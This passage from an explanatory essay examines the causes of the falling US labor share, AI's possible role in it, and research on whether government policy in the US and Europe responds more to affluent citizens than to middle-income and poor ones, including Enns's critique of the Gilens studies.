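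This reverses the order of events in the early-sign argument, in which workers lose economic leverage first and political influence afterwards. If governments cut corporate taxes and weakened unions because the well-off wanted them to, unequal influence came first and the lower labor share was one of its results. The labor share has moved after political upheavals. Drautzberg and colleagues, whose work Grossman and Oberfield discuss, describe such shifts after the French strikes of 1968, which won new protections for workers, and after coups in Argentina that brought in anti-union policies. Finding that the labor share and responsiveness fell together would therefore not show that the first caused the second.

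### Why the explanations add up to too much

When Grossman and Oberfield summed the effects that researchers have attributed to different causes, the total easily came to three or four times the actual fall. Much of the excess is probably double counting. Cheaper computing can help large firms most, which increases concentration and then markups. Cheaper communication makes it easier to move work abroad, which weakens unions. Different researchers can then attribute the same part of the decline to technology, market power, trade or bargaining. Published research is also biased toward causes of the fall, since economists trying to explain it have little reason to write about forces that pushed the labor share up.

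Automation and lost bargaining power can be the same event, when automation removes the jobs in which workers had won the most. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) starts from the fact that employers gain most by automating jobs that pay above the going rate. Suppose a union contract sets a job's pay at $27 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine could do the job for $24. The employer saves $3 an hour by automating, but the economy now spends $24 to free up labor worth $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation pushed Americans out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives, the same gap as in this example, and that the resulting waste canceled 60% to 90% of automation's productivity gains.

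Because these causes overlap, researchers can't yet say what percentage of the decline came from each. The existing research doesn't support treating the whole decline as a loss of workers' leverage.

### When pay rises as the share falls

Hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share, so it can rise while the labor share falls, as happened in the United States over the past year. If output per hour rises by 20% and the labor share falls from 60% to 54%, a 10% drop, hourly pay rises by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08).

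The effect of a falling labor share on welfare depends on the cause. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's model, a fall of a given size comes with large welfare gains if cheaper capital caused it, but modest losses if higher markups did. These results are for an average household that both works and owns capital, so they don't show what happens to people who own very little.

Autor and Kausik (2026) make a stronger claim in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They show that, for any given amount of capital per hour of work, a particular labor share maximizes wages. When the labor share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises output enough to increase pay. They estimate that the labor share is above this level in all twelve industrialized countries they studied, including the United States, Germany and Japan. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the labor share (from 60%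 to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by 2.4%, and that the declining share contributed about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The result assumes that markets are competitive and that new technology or more capital causes the labor share to fall. Autor and Kausik say that a fall caused by market power or rent extraction should lower wages. They also warn that average pay can rise while inequality grows and some workers lose, and that income concentrated among owners could threaten democratic government.

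Another problem with the estimate is that it depends on the units used to measure capital. When σ is 1, the formula for the percentage effect of a 1% rise in the labor share on wages reduces to 1 − (labor share) × ln(capital per hour). With a labor share of 60% and capital of $200 per hour of work, this gives −2.2, so a lower share raises pay. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the amount is 0.2 and the formula gives about +2, so a lower share cuts pay, even though the economy is the same. Pay can rise while the labor share falls, and it did for much of the past few decades, but the estimate seems like weak evidence that labor shares are now too high for workers' own good.

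### What each cause does to leverage

A group has leverage only if others need its cooperation and it can withhold that cooperation. The causes of a falling labor share affect these two conditions differently.

| Cause of the fall | Does production need workers less? | Can workers withhold their work as before? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper capital or automation | Yes, for the work that machines take over | Mostly, though employers can threaten to automate |
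| Moving work abroad | Yes, in the home country | Less easily, because employers can threaten to leave |
| Higher markups | No | Yes |
| Weaker unions | No | Less easily |
| Tax cuts that favor capital-intensive firms | Somewhat | Yes |

Higher markups are the clearest example of a cause that lowers the labor share without making employers less dependent on their workers. They may even make strikes more expensive for a firm's owners. Because owners do not pay strikers, they lose 40% of the value of the output a strike prevents when the labor share is 60%, and 45% when it is 55%. However, higher profits may also give owners more money to spend on politics.

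Weaker unions reduce workers' leverage, and they fairly count as evidence for the early-sign argument. But workers have lost some of their ability to act together, which new laws or organizing could in principle restore, while the economy needs their work as much as ever. The AI argument is that this need will disappear. Among past causes, only automation, cheaper capital and the movement of work abroad resemble that. Even automation can leave a small group of workers with more leverage than before if a largely automated plant cannot run without them.

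### AI's part so far

The elasticity formula gives a reason to expect AI to lower the labor share. Joel Prakken argues in *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) that AI agents can replace workers in some occupations almost perfectly, which raises σ above 1, and that the cost of running them is falling fast. Firms should then buy so much AI that the owners' share of income rises. Wages need not fall as well. In Yango's model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), better AI lowers wages only if it can replace labor far more easily than standard estimates suggest. If Prakken is right about AI agents, those estimates may be too low.

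The US data do not yet show a clear effect of AI on the labor share. Prakken's measure, which excludes production taxes from the total, fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

The correction matters because import duties have risen sharply, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves them in output when it calculates the labor share. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which 54 goes to employees and 6 to production taxes. If these taxes rise to 8 and everyone else's income shrinks in proportion, employees receive 52.9. The uncorrected labor share falls by more than a point, although workers have lost nothing relative to owners.

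Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, takes a similar view of the record low first reported for the second quarter of 2026. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, he attributes the productivity gains behind it mostly to a decade of older automation, cautious hiring after the pandemic and capital spending, and says these gains largely predate the AI boom. In his account, AI has so far mainly concentrated business in fewer firms. The growth of these dominant companies could lower the labor share well before AI replaces many workers.

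Neither analysis rules out an effect that has just begun. Prakken's figures stop at the first quarter of 2026, and the Bureau's measure has fallen since. A national average could also hide losses in the few occupations where AI agents already do much of the work.

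## Whose preferences US policy follows: the Gilens studies and their critics

If the early-sign argument is right, workers who lose leverage in the economy should also lose influence over policy. Testing this requires measuring influence, and the best-known attempt to do so for the United States is by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who compared what Americans at different incomes told pollsters with what the federal government then did. Gilens concluded in a 2005 article, and again in the 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*, that when poor and middle-income Americans disagree with the affluent, their preferences have almost no relation to policy.

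*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) reports that more than 8,250 academic works have cited the Gilens studies. Enns reproduced the numbers exactly and showed that they do not support Gilens's conclusion, though they do not support the opposite conclusion either.

### Matching polls with outcomes

Gilens collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored or opposed a specific change in federal policy. After he excluded constitutional amendments, Supreme Court rulings, proposals with an unclear outcome and surveys without income data, 1,779 proposals remained. Because the surveys grouped incomes in different ways, he fitted a curve relating income to support for each question. He used it to estimate support among the poor, the middle and the affluent, defined here as people at the 10th, 50th and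 90th percentiles of income. Research assistants then searched news reports and government records and found that the government had adopted about a third of the proposed changes within four years.

Pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues, so the data contain few of the narrow tax breaks and subsidies that only one or two companies care about. If anything, this should make the public look more influential than it is.

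The analysis rests on a simple equation:

Policy = α + β × Preferences

Policy is the chance that the government adopts a proposal, and Preferences is the share of a group that supports it. The slope, β, is responsiveness, and the intercept, α, is the chance of adoption when no one in the group supports the proposal. Suppose one government's chance of adopting a proposal is 10% plus half the level of support, and another's is 30% plus half the level of support. A proposal with 40% support has a 30% chance under the first government and a 50% chance under the second. The governments are equally responsive, because 10 more points of support add 5 points to the chance of adoption in both, but the second is more likely to adopt a proposal at every level of support.

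A straight line can predict chances below zero or above 100%, so Gilens worked with odds. The odds of support are the number of supporters per opponent, so 80% support means odds of 4. The model is then

odds of adoption = c × (odds of support)^β

where c plays the part of the intercept and equals the odds of adoption when the group is evenly split. If β is 0, support makes no difference. If β is 0.5, a rise in support from 50% to 80% doubles the odds of adoption, since 4^0.5 is 2.

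Across all 1,779 proposals, the slope was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. A proposal with 80% support among the poor therefore had about 1.5 times the odds of adoption of one with 50% support. Among the affluent, the same difference in support went with about twice the odds. Policy seemed to respond to both groups, though more to the affluent.

These slopes are weak evidence of who has influence, because the groups mostly want the same things. Across the proposals, support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among the poor and 0.94 with support among the middle, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together in a straight line. Gilens therefore estimated the slopes again using only the proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 points.

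| Proposals analyzed | Slope for the lower-income group | Slope for the affluent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,779 (poor and affluent) | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 723 with a gap between the poor and the affluent | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 322 with a gap between the middle and the affluent | −0.01 | 0.47 |

For the 723 proposals, the estimated chance of adoption rises from 20% to 47% as support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%, but only from 34% to 35% for the same rise in support among the poor. People with middle incomes seem to have no more influence than the poor, and Gilens found much the same for people at the 70th income percentile.

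### Interest groups

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, added organized interests to the comparison. They took the groups that *Fortune* magazine listed as the most powerful in Washington, plus ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and recorded which favored or opposed each proposal. They then used one model to estimate the separate effects of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and interest groups, holding the other two constant in each case.

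Considered alone, support among middle-income Americans was clearly associated with policy, with a coefficient of 0.64. In a model that included all three groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two groups held at neutral, a proposal had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five of the affluent supported it and 45% if four in five did. The chance rose from 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a proposal and none favored it to 47% when interest groups strongly favored it. It stayed at about 30% regardless of the level of middle-income support.

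Gilens and Page also separated business groups from mass-membership groups such as unions, the retirees' organization AARP and the National Rifle Association. The coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass groups, mostly because about twice as many business groups took a side on the typical issue. Individual groups of the two kinds had about equal influence. Unions and AARP tended to want what the average citizen wanted, whereas business groups' positions had a slight negative correlation with it. If these estimates are right, ordinary Americans probably lost some influence in Washington, as well as bargaining power at work, as unions declined.

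The system also blocks many changes that large majorities want. When 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Even with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups, the figure was 56%.

Gilens and Page wrote that average citizens often get the policies they favor, but only because the affluent favor them too, and called this "democracy by coincidence". In the terms used here, congruence is fairly high, but responsiveness to the average citizen is close to zero.

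### Early objections

One early objection was that the middle and the affluent agree so often that the middle has little to complain about. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), pointed out that the two groups often agree on what to do even when their levels of support differ. If 60% of the middle and 75% of the affluent favor a proposal, majorities of both want it to pass despite the 15-point gap. Enns found that even where the two groups' support diverged, policy ended up about where it would have been if the government had responded only to the middle.

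Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that affluent Americans were twice as likely as middle-income Americans to see the policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this gap came from only 5.1% of the proposals. If middle-income Americans had done as well as the affluent on those, about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of all the proposals, would have been different over more than two decades.

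Twenty outcomes could still matter a great deal, because one tax law can affect people more than dozens of minor measures. Gilens and Page note that affluent and middle-income Americans disagree about issues including trade, taxes, corporate regulation, abortion and school prayer.

Other critics counted how often each group got its way when most middle-income Americans disagreed with most affluent ones. Bashir, whose work Enns cites, found 185 such proposals, and the middle got its way on 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reported a similar result in 2017, which the polling podcast Strength In Numbers describes as close to a coin flip. They also found that the advantage of the affluent in Gilens and Page's model disappeared when they limited the model to these disagreements, where the advantage should have been greatest.

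A win rate near one half is hard to reconcile with the idea that the affluent nearly always prevail. But it only measures how often policy matches the middle's preferences, which could happen about half the time even if the middle had no influence. In these disagreements, the middle prefers the status quo more often than the affluent do, and the status quo usually survives. Suppose the middle opposes change in 60 of 100 disagreements, and the government adopts a third of all proposals regardless of anyone's opinion. The middle then wins 40 of those 60 and about 13 of the other 40, a win rate of 53%.

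Bashir also ran simulations suggesting that Gilens and Page's model could easily produce an estimate near zero for middle-income Americans when their true effect was large. This criticism was less successful. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only the 5% or so of simulated datasets in which middle-income preferences happened to have an unusually weak association with policy. Without that filter and a second error, fewer than 1% of the simulations gave a result near zero.

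Another objection is that the affluent in these data are not very rich. Their household income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. In 2022, the 90th percentile of household income was $155,400, which two teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Enns compared the general public's opinions with those of very wealthy people surveyed in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. The correlation across 66 questions was 0.67, far below the 0.94 between the middle and the affluent, which implies that the affluent resemble the middle more than they resemble the very rich.

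Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this. In a 2011 survey, the opinions of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. If the views of the affluent are somewhat closer to those of the very rich than the views of the middle are, some of the influence of the very rich will show up in the data as influence of the affluent. Gilens and Page therefore thought their estimates were probably too low. They may be right, but the data don't show how much of the effect comes from billionaires and how much, if any, comes from two-teacher households.

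### How looking only at disagreements misleads

Enns's 2026 article raises a more basic objection, that keeping only the proposals on which groups disagree can hide the influence of a group that has as much influence as any other. Many researchers have copied this method, which seems natural because it looks for influence where people disagree.

A small example shows how, using four levels of support that a reader suggested in a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires"* (2026). Suppose a proposal's chance of passing is the average of poor and rich support, plus 10 percentage points if the rich support it more than the poor do, and minus 10 if they support it less.

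| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Average | Adjustment | Chance of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% | +10 | 60% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | −10 | 40% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |

The average weights both groups' support equally. The adjustment represents anything else that makes the proposals the rich prefer easier to pass, such as lobbying by businesses that happen to want the same proposals.

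Across all four proposals, the slope is 0.54 for the poor and 0.85 for the rich. A researcher who keeps only the proposals with a gap between rich and poor is left with B and C. From one to the other, support among the poor rises by 40 points while the chance of adoption falls by 20, so the slope is −0.5 for the poor and +0.5 for the rich. In this subset, the government seems to do the opposite of what the poor want, although their support counts as much as that of the rich.

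Enns split Gilens's 723 proposals into those the affluent supported more than the poor did and those they supported less. Within each set, the chance of adoption rose with support among the poor. But the proposals the affluent preferred passed more often than those the poor preferred, even though they tended to have less support among the poor. As a result, a single line fitted to both sets, relating adoption to support among the poor, is almost flat. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each part of a dataset vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined. For the affluent, combining the sets makes the line too steep.

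Dropping the proposals with small gaps makes the distortion worse by separating the two sets further. Support among the poor must be above 10% to exceed support among the affluent by more than 10 points, and below 90% to fall more than 10 points short of it. The distortion is milder in the real data than in the four-proposal example, because the two groups' support still correlates at 0.60 across the 723 proposals. It is enough to lower the slope for the poor to about zero, though not below.

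Enns simulated a country in which the poor and the affluent have equal influence, with a true slope of 0.164 for each group. The simulated opinions had the same averages, ranges and correlation as the real ones, and proposals that the affluent preferred were easier to pass, as in the real data. Enns generated 1,000 datasets and applied Gilens's method to each. The median estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. Gilens's results are therefore what one would expect if both groups had equal influence.

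Giving each set its own intercept should remove the distortion. Enns added a variable, the group intercept, that equals 1 when the affluent support a proposal more than the poor do and 0 when they support it less. On the same 723 real proposals, the slopes became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. Enns also trimmed the data until both sets had the same spread of support, which gave slopes of 0.44 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

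The results for the middle are less clear. With the group intercept, its slope rose from −0.01 to 0.25, compared with 0.41 for the affluent. But the 0.25 is based on only 322 proposals and could be due to chance. Trimming gave a slope of 0.66 for the middle, though from just 166 proposals.

The gap method also gives strange results for other groups. Researchers who used it on Gilens's data found that policy did not respond to women at all, or even moved against their wishes. The method also shows no clear response to Democrats or independents over two decades. Women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men, so a government that ignored them would be taking a large electoral risk. Adding a group intercept makes the slopes for women, Democrats and independents clearly positive. A flaw in the method seems a much likelier explanation than a government that ignored most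 of the electorate.

### Why the correction does not settle whose preferences count

Enns warns against taking the slopes of 0.33 and 0.31 as evidence that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. When Enns simulated a country in which only the affluent had influence, the corrected method still produced a slope of 0.31 for the poor.

| | Corrected slope for the poor | Corrected slope for the affluent |
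| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation: equal influence | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Simulation: only the affluent have influence | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Simulation: only the poor have influence | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Real data | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The real figures fit all three simulated countries about equally well. Each slope comes from a model that includes only one group's support, and the groups' opinions are so similar, even on proposals with a gap, that the slope for a group without influence reflects the effect of the group that has it. As a result, the original method can miss real influence, and the corrected method can show influence for a group that has none.

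Gilens and Page put both groups into one model to separate their influence. But the preferences of the middle and the affluent have a correlation of 0.94, so the groups differ on very few proposals and the estimates are unstable. Before any correction, the coefficients were −0.93 for the middle and 1.66 for the affluent. Taken literally, the government does the opposite of what the middle wants. Gilens and Page considered these figures implausible and blamed survey errors that affect both groups in the same way, such as those caused by question wording. Gilens had estimated the size of these errors by comparing 161 sets of similar questions from the same year. Gilens and Page used his estimate to remove 17% of the measured overlap between the two groups, which lowered the correlation to 0.78. The well-known coefficient of 0.03 for the middle depends on this correction.

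Enns argues that 17% is too high, because similar questions can get different answers for other reasons. Sampling error could account for roughly a sixth of that figure, and possibly much more. People may also have changed their minds between surveys, or the questions may have asked about different things. In one pair, the first question asked about making privacy violations a criminal offense, and the second asked about laws that could put offending companies out of business. Support for the harsher version was 13 to 16 points lower in every income group, which looks more like a real difference in opinion than an error.

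No one knows the correct figure, and the results change a lot with the choice. When Enns instead corrected for random error in each group's answers, using Gilens's own estimates of how reliable the data are, the estimates were 0.98 for the middle and −0.18 for the affluent, roughly the reverse of the published result. Applying both corrections at once gave absurd estimates of −10.02 and 11.14. The estimate for interest groups stayed between 0.45 and 0.55 because their positions have little correlation with public opinion. That makes the finding about interest groups considerably more trustworthy than the finding about the middle.

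Some researchers predict policy from the size of the gap, but this doesn't help either. If R is support among the rich and P is support among the poor, then β × (R − P) equals β × R − β × P. The model therefore forces the two groups' effects to be equal and opposite, which is what it is supposed to test. When Enns simulated data in which both groups had equal influence, this approach found a significant difference 31% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

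### Whether the higher intercept is an advantage

Even after Enns's correction, proposals are more likely to pass when the affluent support them more than the poor do. Under the corrected model, a proposal that half of the poor support has a 45% chance of adoption if the affluent support it more than the poor do, and a 20% chance if they support it less.

In the exchange he published, Gelman told Enns that this sounded close to what people had taken from Gilens's work all along, and asked whether the political conclusions had really changed. He suggested that most people had always understood "politicians listen to rich people, not you" as a relative statement.

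Enns replied that even if the pattern is an advantage, it works differently from responsiveness. The political scientist Robert Erikson had suggested in 2015 that proposals favored by the poor might face a harder political environment, which could include opposition from business groups, the very rich or legislators themselves. In a comment on Enns's article, the political theorist Terry Bouricius similarly suggests that members of Congress, nearly all of whom are in the top 10% of incomes, may share the views of other affluent people without any pressure from them.

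There is a hint of this in the data. Among proposals that half of the affluent support, the corrected model gives a 38% chance of adoption if the poor support them less than the affluent do, and 24% if the poor support them more. A third factor that favors one kind of proposal seems a more likely explanation than a government deliberately punishing proposals for being popular with the poor, which is hard to imagine. Enns also doubts that policymakers know enough about the gaps in support to act on them.

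Enns also doubts that the pattern benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. In 1989, 17% of the affluent and 30% of the poor supported a proposal to increase the defense budget. The model gives the Medicare cut a higher chance of adoption because the affluent supported it more than the poor did. But 83% of the affluent did not support the cut, so its higher chance hardly looks like a privilege. Among popular proposals, 84% of the affluent wanted a presidential line-item veto and 84% wanted to put $600 billion of the budget surplus into Medicare. The model gives the Medicare proposal a lower chance than the veto only because the poor wanted it even more than the affluent did.

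These cases show that the affluent often don't get what they want. They are less convincing as an answer to Gelman, whose point was about how the affluent do compared with everyone else. If the government adopts some unpopular policies, a group has an advantage when those policies tend to be ones it dislikes less than others do.

The four-proposal example also shows how hard it can be to tell an intercept from influence. Equal weights plus an adjustment gave adoption chances of 20%, 60%, 40% and 80%. The chances are the same if there is no adjustment and the government gives the rich three times the weight of the poor. For proposal B, a quarter of 30 plus three quarters of 70 is 60, and for proposal C, a quarter of 70 plus three quarters of 30 is 40. The results differ only for gaps of other sizes. If 45% of the poor and 55% of the rich support a proposal, its chance is 60% with the adjustment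 and 52.5% with unequal weights. Telling the two rules apart in practice would take many proposals with different gaps and very accurate polls.

The distinction matters for the early-sign argument because decoupling would show up as a fall in the slope. A country where the poor's favorite proposals always start at a disadvantage is unfair to them, but more support could still improve those proposals' chances. If the slope were zero, persuasion or organizing among the poor would make no difference unless it also changed the minds of the affluent.

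Neither Gilens nor Page seems to have published a reply to the 2026 article, although Enns thanks Gilens for comments on it.

### The public as a whole

Since the data cannot separate income groups, Enns used them to ask whether policy responds to the public as a whole. Public opinion is almost uncorrelated with the positions of business groups (−0.07) and only weakly correlated with those of mass-membership groups (0.13), so a model can separate its effect from theirs.

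With all variables rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Enns estimated a slope of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the slopes for the public and business is small enough to be due to chance. After a correction for random measurement error, the public's slope was almost twice that of business. Because of the rescaling, these slopes are not comparable with the 0.31 and 0.49 from Gilens's original analysis. Each of Enns's slopes compares the lowest value in the data with the highest, so their ranking also depends on how widely opinion and group positions vary.

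This is fairly good evidence that federal policy moves with public opinion even when business groups' positions are held constant, which conflicts with the popular idea that Congress listens only to lobbyists. But the public includes the affluent, and its opinions correlate equally (0.95) with those of the affluent and those of the poor. The model has no separate variable for the affluent, so the slope for public opinion would still be large if only their opinions mattered.

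The estimates also pool proposals from about two decades, so they describe average responsiveness over that period and do not show whether it fell as the labor share fell. Enns recommends other evidence for finding out who has influence, including surveys of specific groups, field experiments with legislators, and studies that link campaign donations to what legislators do.

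## Unequal responsiveness in other democracies and over time

The United States has more economic inequality, weaker unions, lower turnout and more private money in its campaigns than most of Europe. If these differences explain why US policy seems to follow the affluent, European governments should favor the affluent less. Most published estimates do not show this, though many share the problems of the US research.

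### What 25 studies found

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reviewed 25 studies with 1,163 estimates of how strongly policies or legislators' votes respond to people at different incomes. The response to the rich was clearly stronger than the response to the poor in about two thirds of 308 comparisons. It was weaker in 12% and roughly equal in 5%, and the rest were ambiguous. The response to the rich was also stronger than the response to the middle class in about 60% of 232 comparisons, most often by less than a factor of two.

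In 32% of the comparisons of rich and poor, policy moved with the wishes of the rich and against those of the poor. This was the most common result, which is odd because the two groups mostly want the same things. Of these results, 96% came from models that included several groups' preferences at once. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate a 59% chance of such a result in these models and an 8% chance in models that include one group at a time.

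Polling errors can make a joint model overstate the influence of the rich. Suppose the rich and the poor want the same things and policy follows their shared wishes, but polls measure the views of the rich perfectly and those of the poor with some random error. The polls of the poor then add no information beyond the polls of the rich, so the model attributes all the influence to the rich. Something like this could happen in practice, because people with higher incomes tend to know more about politics and may answer policy questions more consistently.

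Elkjær and Klitgaard looked for signs of such an artifact by comparing countries. They argue that if joint models measured real influence, switching to a joint model should make less difference in Europe, where the poor have more say. The switch made as much difference there as in the United States. This is some evidence of an artifact, but it depends on the European poor having more say, which is part of what the studies were meant to test.

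Even in models that include one income group at a time, policy was usually more strongly associated with the preferences of the rich than with those of the poor (68% of cases) or the middle class (61%). The choice of model therefore affects the size of the rich's advantage more than its direction. But as with Gilens's data, these models cannot show which group influences policy.

Studies of other countries found that policy moved with the rich and against the poor in about 7 of 10 comparisons, while US studies found this in 3 of 10. Elkjær and Klitgaard think the difference is partly because researchers outside the United States rely more on joint models. For the rich and the middle class, the results were almost the same in both sets of studies.

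### Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden

Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer built a dataset like Gilens's for Germany, as did Schakel for the Netherlands, Mathisen for Norway and Persson for Sweden. In a chapter of *Unequal Democracies*, a 2023 book on public opinion and redistribution, Mathisen and colleagues combined the four datasets and focused on people with middle incomes. Theories of democracy usually predict that these voters decide elections, so it would be more surprising for a government to favor the affluent over the middle than over the poor.

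| Country | Years | Policies | Adopted within two years | Estimated advantage of the affluent over the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 1998–2016 | 266 | 57% | 1.53 |
| Netherlands | 1979–2012 | 291 | 20% | 1.13 |
| Norway | 1966–2014 | 557 | 21% | 0.69 |
| Sweden | 1960–2012 | 844 | 13% | 0.43 |

The last column shows how much a policy's chance of adoption rises with the gap between affluent and middle-income support, holding middle-income support constant. In Germany, when the gap is 10 points larger in favor of the affluent, the chance of adoption is about 15 points higher. Comparisons between countries are risky, however, because the German data come from commercial pollsters, who tend to ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing, while the Swedish data come from academic surveys.

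Several of these results depend on the preference-gap method, which keeps only proposals on which groups differ and can hide the influence of one of them. Enns lists Schakel's Dutch study and Mathisen's Norwegian study as examples. Mathisen and colleagues also applied the method to the combined data. For the 740 policies on which affluent and middle-income support differed by at least 10 points, they found a slope of 0.54 for the affluent and −0.09 for the middle. The −0.09 slope is no better evidence that governments ignore the middle than Gilens's similar figure for the United States.

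The estimates in the table use every policy, but they have a different problem. If A is support among the affluent and M is support among the middle, the model contains

β × (A − M) + γ × M = β × A + (γ − β) × M

The right-hand side is an ordinary joint model of the two groups, a point Enns makes about several studies that use the gap as a variable. When no left-wing party is in government, Mathisen and colleagues' combined estimates are 1.16 for β and 0.30 for γ, so the implied slope for middle-income support is −0.86. Taken literally, 10 more points of middle-income support would lower a policy's chance of adoption by almost 9 points. Mathisen and colleagues had also found negative slopes in ordinary joint models and considered them a likely statistical artifact, which rewriting the model in terms of the gap does not remove.

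Their simplest estimates avoid both problems by using all the policies and one income group at a time. Across the four countries, the slope for the middle was about half as steep as for the affluent, and the slope for the poor was about a quarter as steep. These figures suggest some tilt toward the affluent, but they do not prove unequal influence, for the same reasons as in the US research.

Mathisen and colleagues also tested whether unequal responsiveness depends on which parties govern. In Sweden, the estimated advantage of the affluent over the middle fell from 0.94 when no left-wing party was in the cabinet to 0.08 when left-wing parties held every post. The German and Dutch estimates also fell, but by amounts that could be due to chance. In Norway, the affluent had an advantage only under left-leaning governments, but this reversal disappeared when the analysis covered only economic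 and welfare policies.

These comparisons between governments seem somewhat more trustworthy than the overall size of the advantage, because polling errors should affect the estimates for left and right governments in similar ways. Another possible explanation for the results is that affluent people, who follow politics more closely, take their opinions from politicians. Policy would then match their views even if politicians paid them no special attention. Mathisen and colleagues reply that it would be strange for the affluent to take their opinions from some governments and not others.

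Studies find that governments in Sweden and Germany respond more to the affluent, yet both countries redistribute far more than the United States. Both can be true partly because the studies measure responses to proposed changes, and those proposals start from different levels of redistribution. Left-wing parties and unions had already built generous welfare states in Europe by the 1970s, and even affluent Europeans came to support them. A government there could follow the affluent on every new proposal and still redistribute far more than the United States does.

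### How large the edge is across Europe

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, studied about 3,000 policy proposals in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017, using the answers of about two million people. Their main measure was congruence, the share of a group who had favored a change that happened within five years or opposed one that did not. Averaged over all proposals, congruence was 53.7% for the poorest fifth, 55.1% for the middle three fifths and 57.1% for the richest fifth.

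Policy matched the wishes of the rich 3.4 percentage points more often than those of the poor. This gap was small but persistent, as the rich did better on 64% of the proposals and, on average, in 92% of the years. Differences between countries were larger. Policy matched the wishes of poor people about 58% of the time in Denmark and Portugal, compared with just over 50% in Switzerland.

Part of the rich's edge could exist even if no one had influence, because the rich support change less often than the poor and most governments leave most things as they are. On average, 48.0% of the rich and 51.3% of the poor supported a proposed change. If governments adopted a third of all proposals at random, congruence would be about 50.7% for the rich and 49.6% for the poor, a gap of 1.1 points. The effect could be much larger in Sweden, where average support for change in Mathisen and colleagues' data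 was 48% among the affluent and 55% among the poor. Adopting 13% of proposals at random there would give the affluent an edge of about 5 points.

Persson and Sundell tested four common explanations for the edge: economic inequality, weak campaign finance rules, low turnout and low union density (the share of employees who belong to a union). None had a statistically significant relationship with the size of the edge, and the estimate for inequality had the opposite sign to what the theory predicts. Their models allowed for fixed differences between countries, so the estimates mostly reflect whether the edge changed when conditions within a country did.

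The result for unions matters most here because union decline is one of the clearer ways workers have lost leverage. In Persson and Sundell's model, a 20-point fall in union density goes with an increase of 0.2 points in the edge of the rich. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 1.3 points to an increase of 1.7, or half the average edge. The test therefore does not support the idea that weaker unions make policy less equal, but it is too imprecise to rule it out. The campaign finance test covered only whether parties had to disclose donations, not how much anyone could give.

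Richer people vote differently from poorer people, but that does not explain their advantage in policy either. Lindqvist, Persson and colleagues (2026), in *Poor choices?*, matched the opinions and party choices of about 290,000 people in 32 European countries with the governments that followed. Policy matched the views of the top tenth by income 57.5% of the time, and those of the bottom tenth 52.2%. The top tenth were also more likely to vote (85% against 73%), to choose the party closest to their views, and to see their preferred party in government (50.8% against 47.1%).

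These differences explain very little of the gap. Having one's preferred party in government raised congruence by 0.87 points. The top tenth were 3.7 percentage points more likely to have their preferred party in government, so this accounts for about 0.03 points (0.037 × 0.87) of a gap of more than 5. Controlling for all the measures of party choice and government together barely changed the estimated effect of income.

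Lindqvist and colleagues conclude that the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in lobbying after elections or in parties that all offer platforms closer to what the affluent want. If the parties' platforms are the cause, elections would still matter, but voting differently would not help much. Their result is hard to reconcile with the finding that left-wing governments favor the affluent less, though they suggest the combined effect of voting and party differences may be too small to detect in their data.

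### The case that the middle class still gets its way

Elkjær and Iversen defend the older view that democracies mainly serve the middle class. In an earlier study of 21 democracies, they found that short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while its long-run level followed those of the middle class. They argue that better-informed people adjust their survey answers more closely to economic conditions, so studies of short-term changes can make the rich look decisive even when the middle class determines policy in the long run.

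In their chapter of *Unequal Democracies*, they set opinion polls aside and look at who gains from taxes and spending. Their main measure, using data from 18 rich democracies between 1974 and 2016, is

transfer rate = net transfers to the middle / net income of the richest tenth

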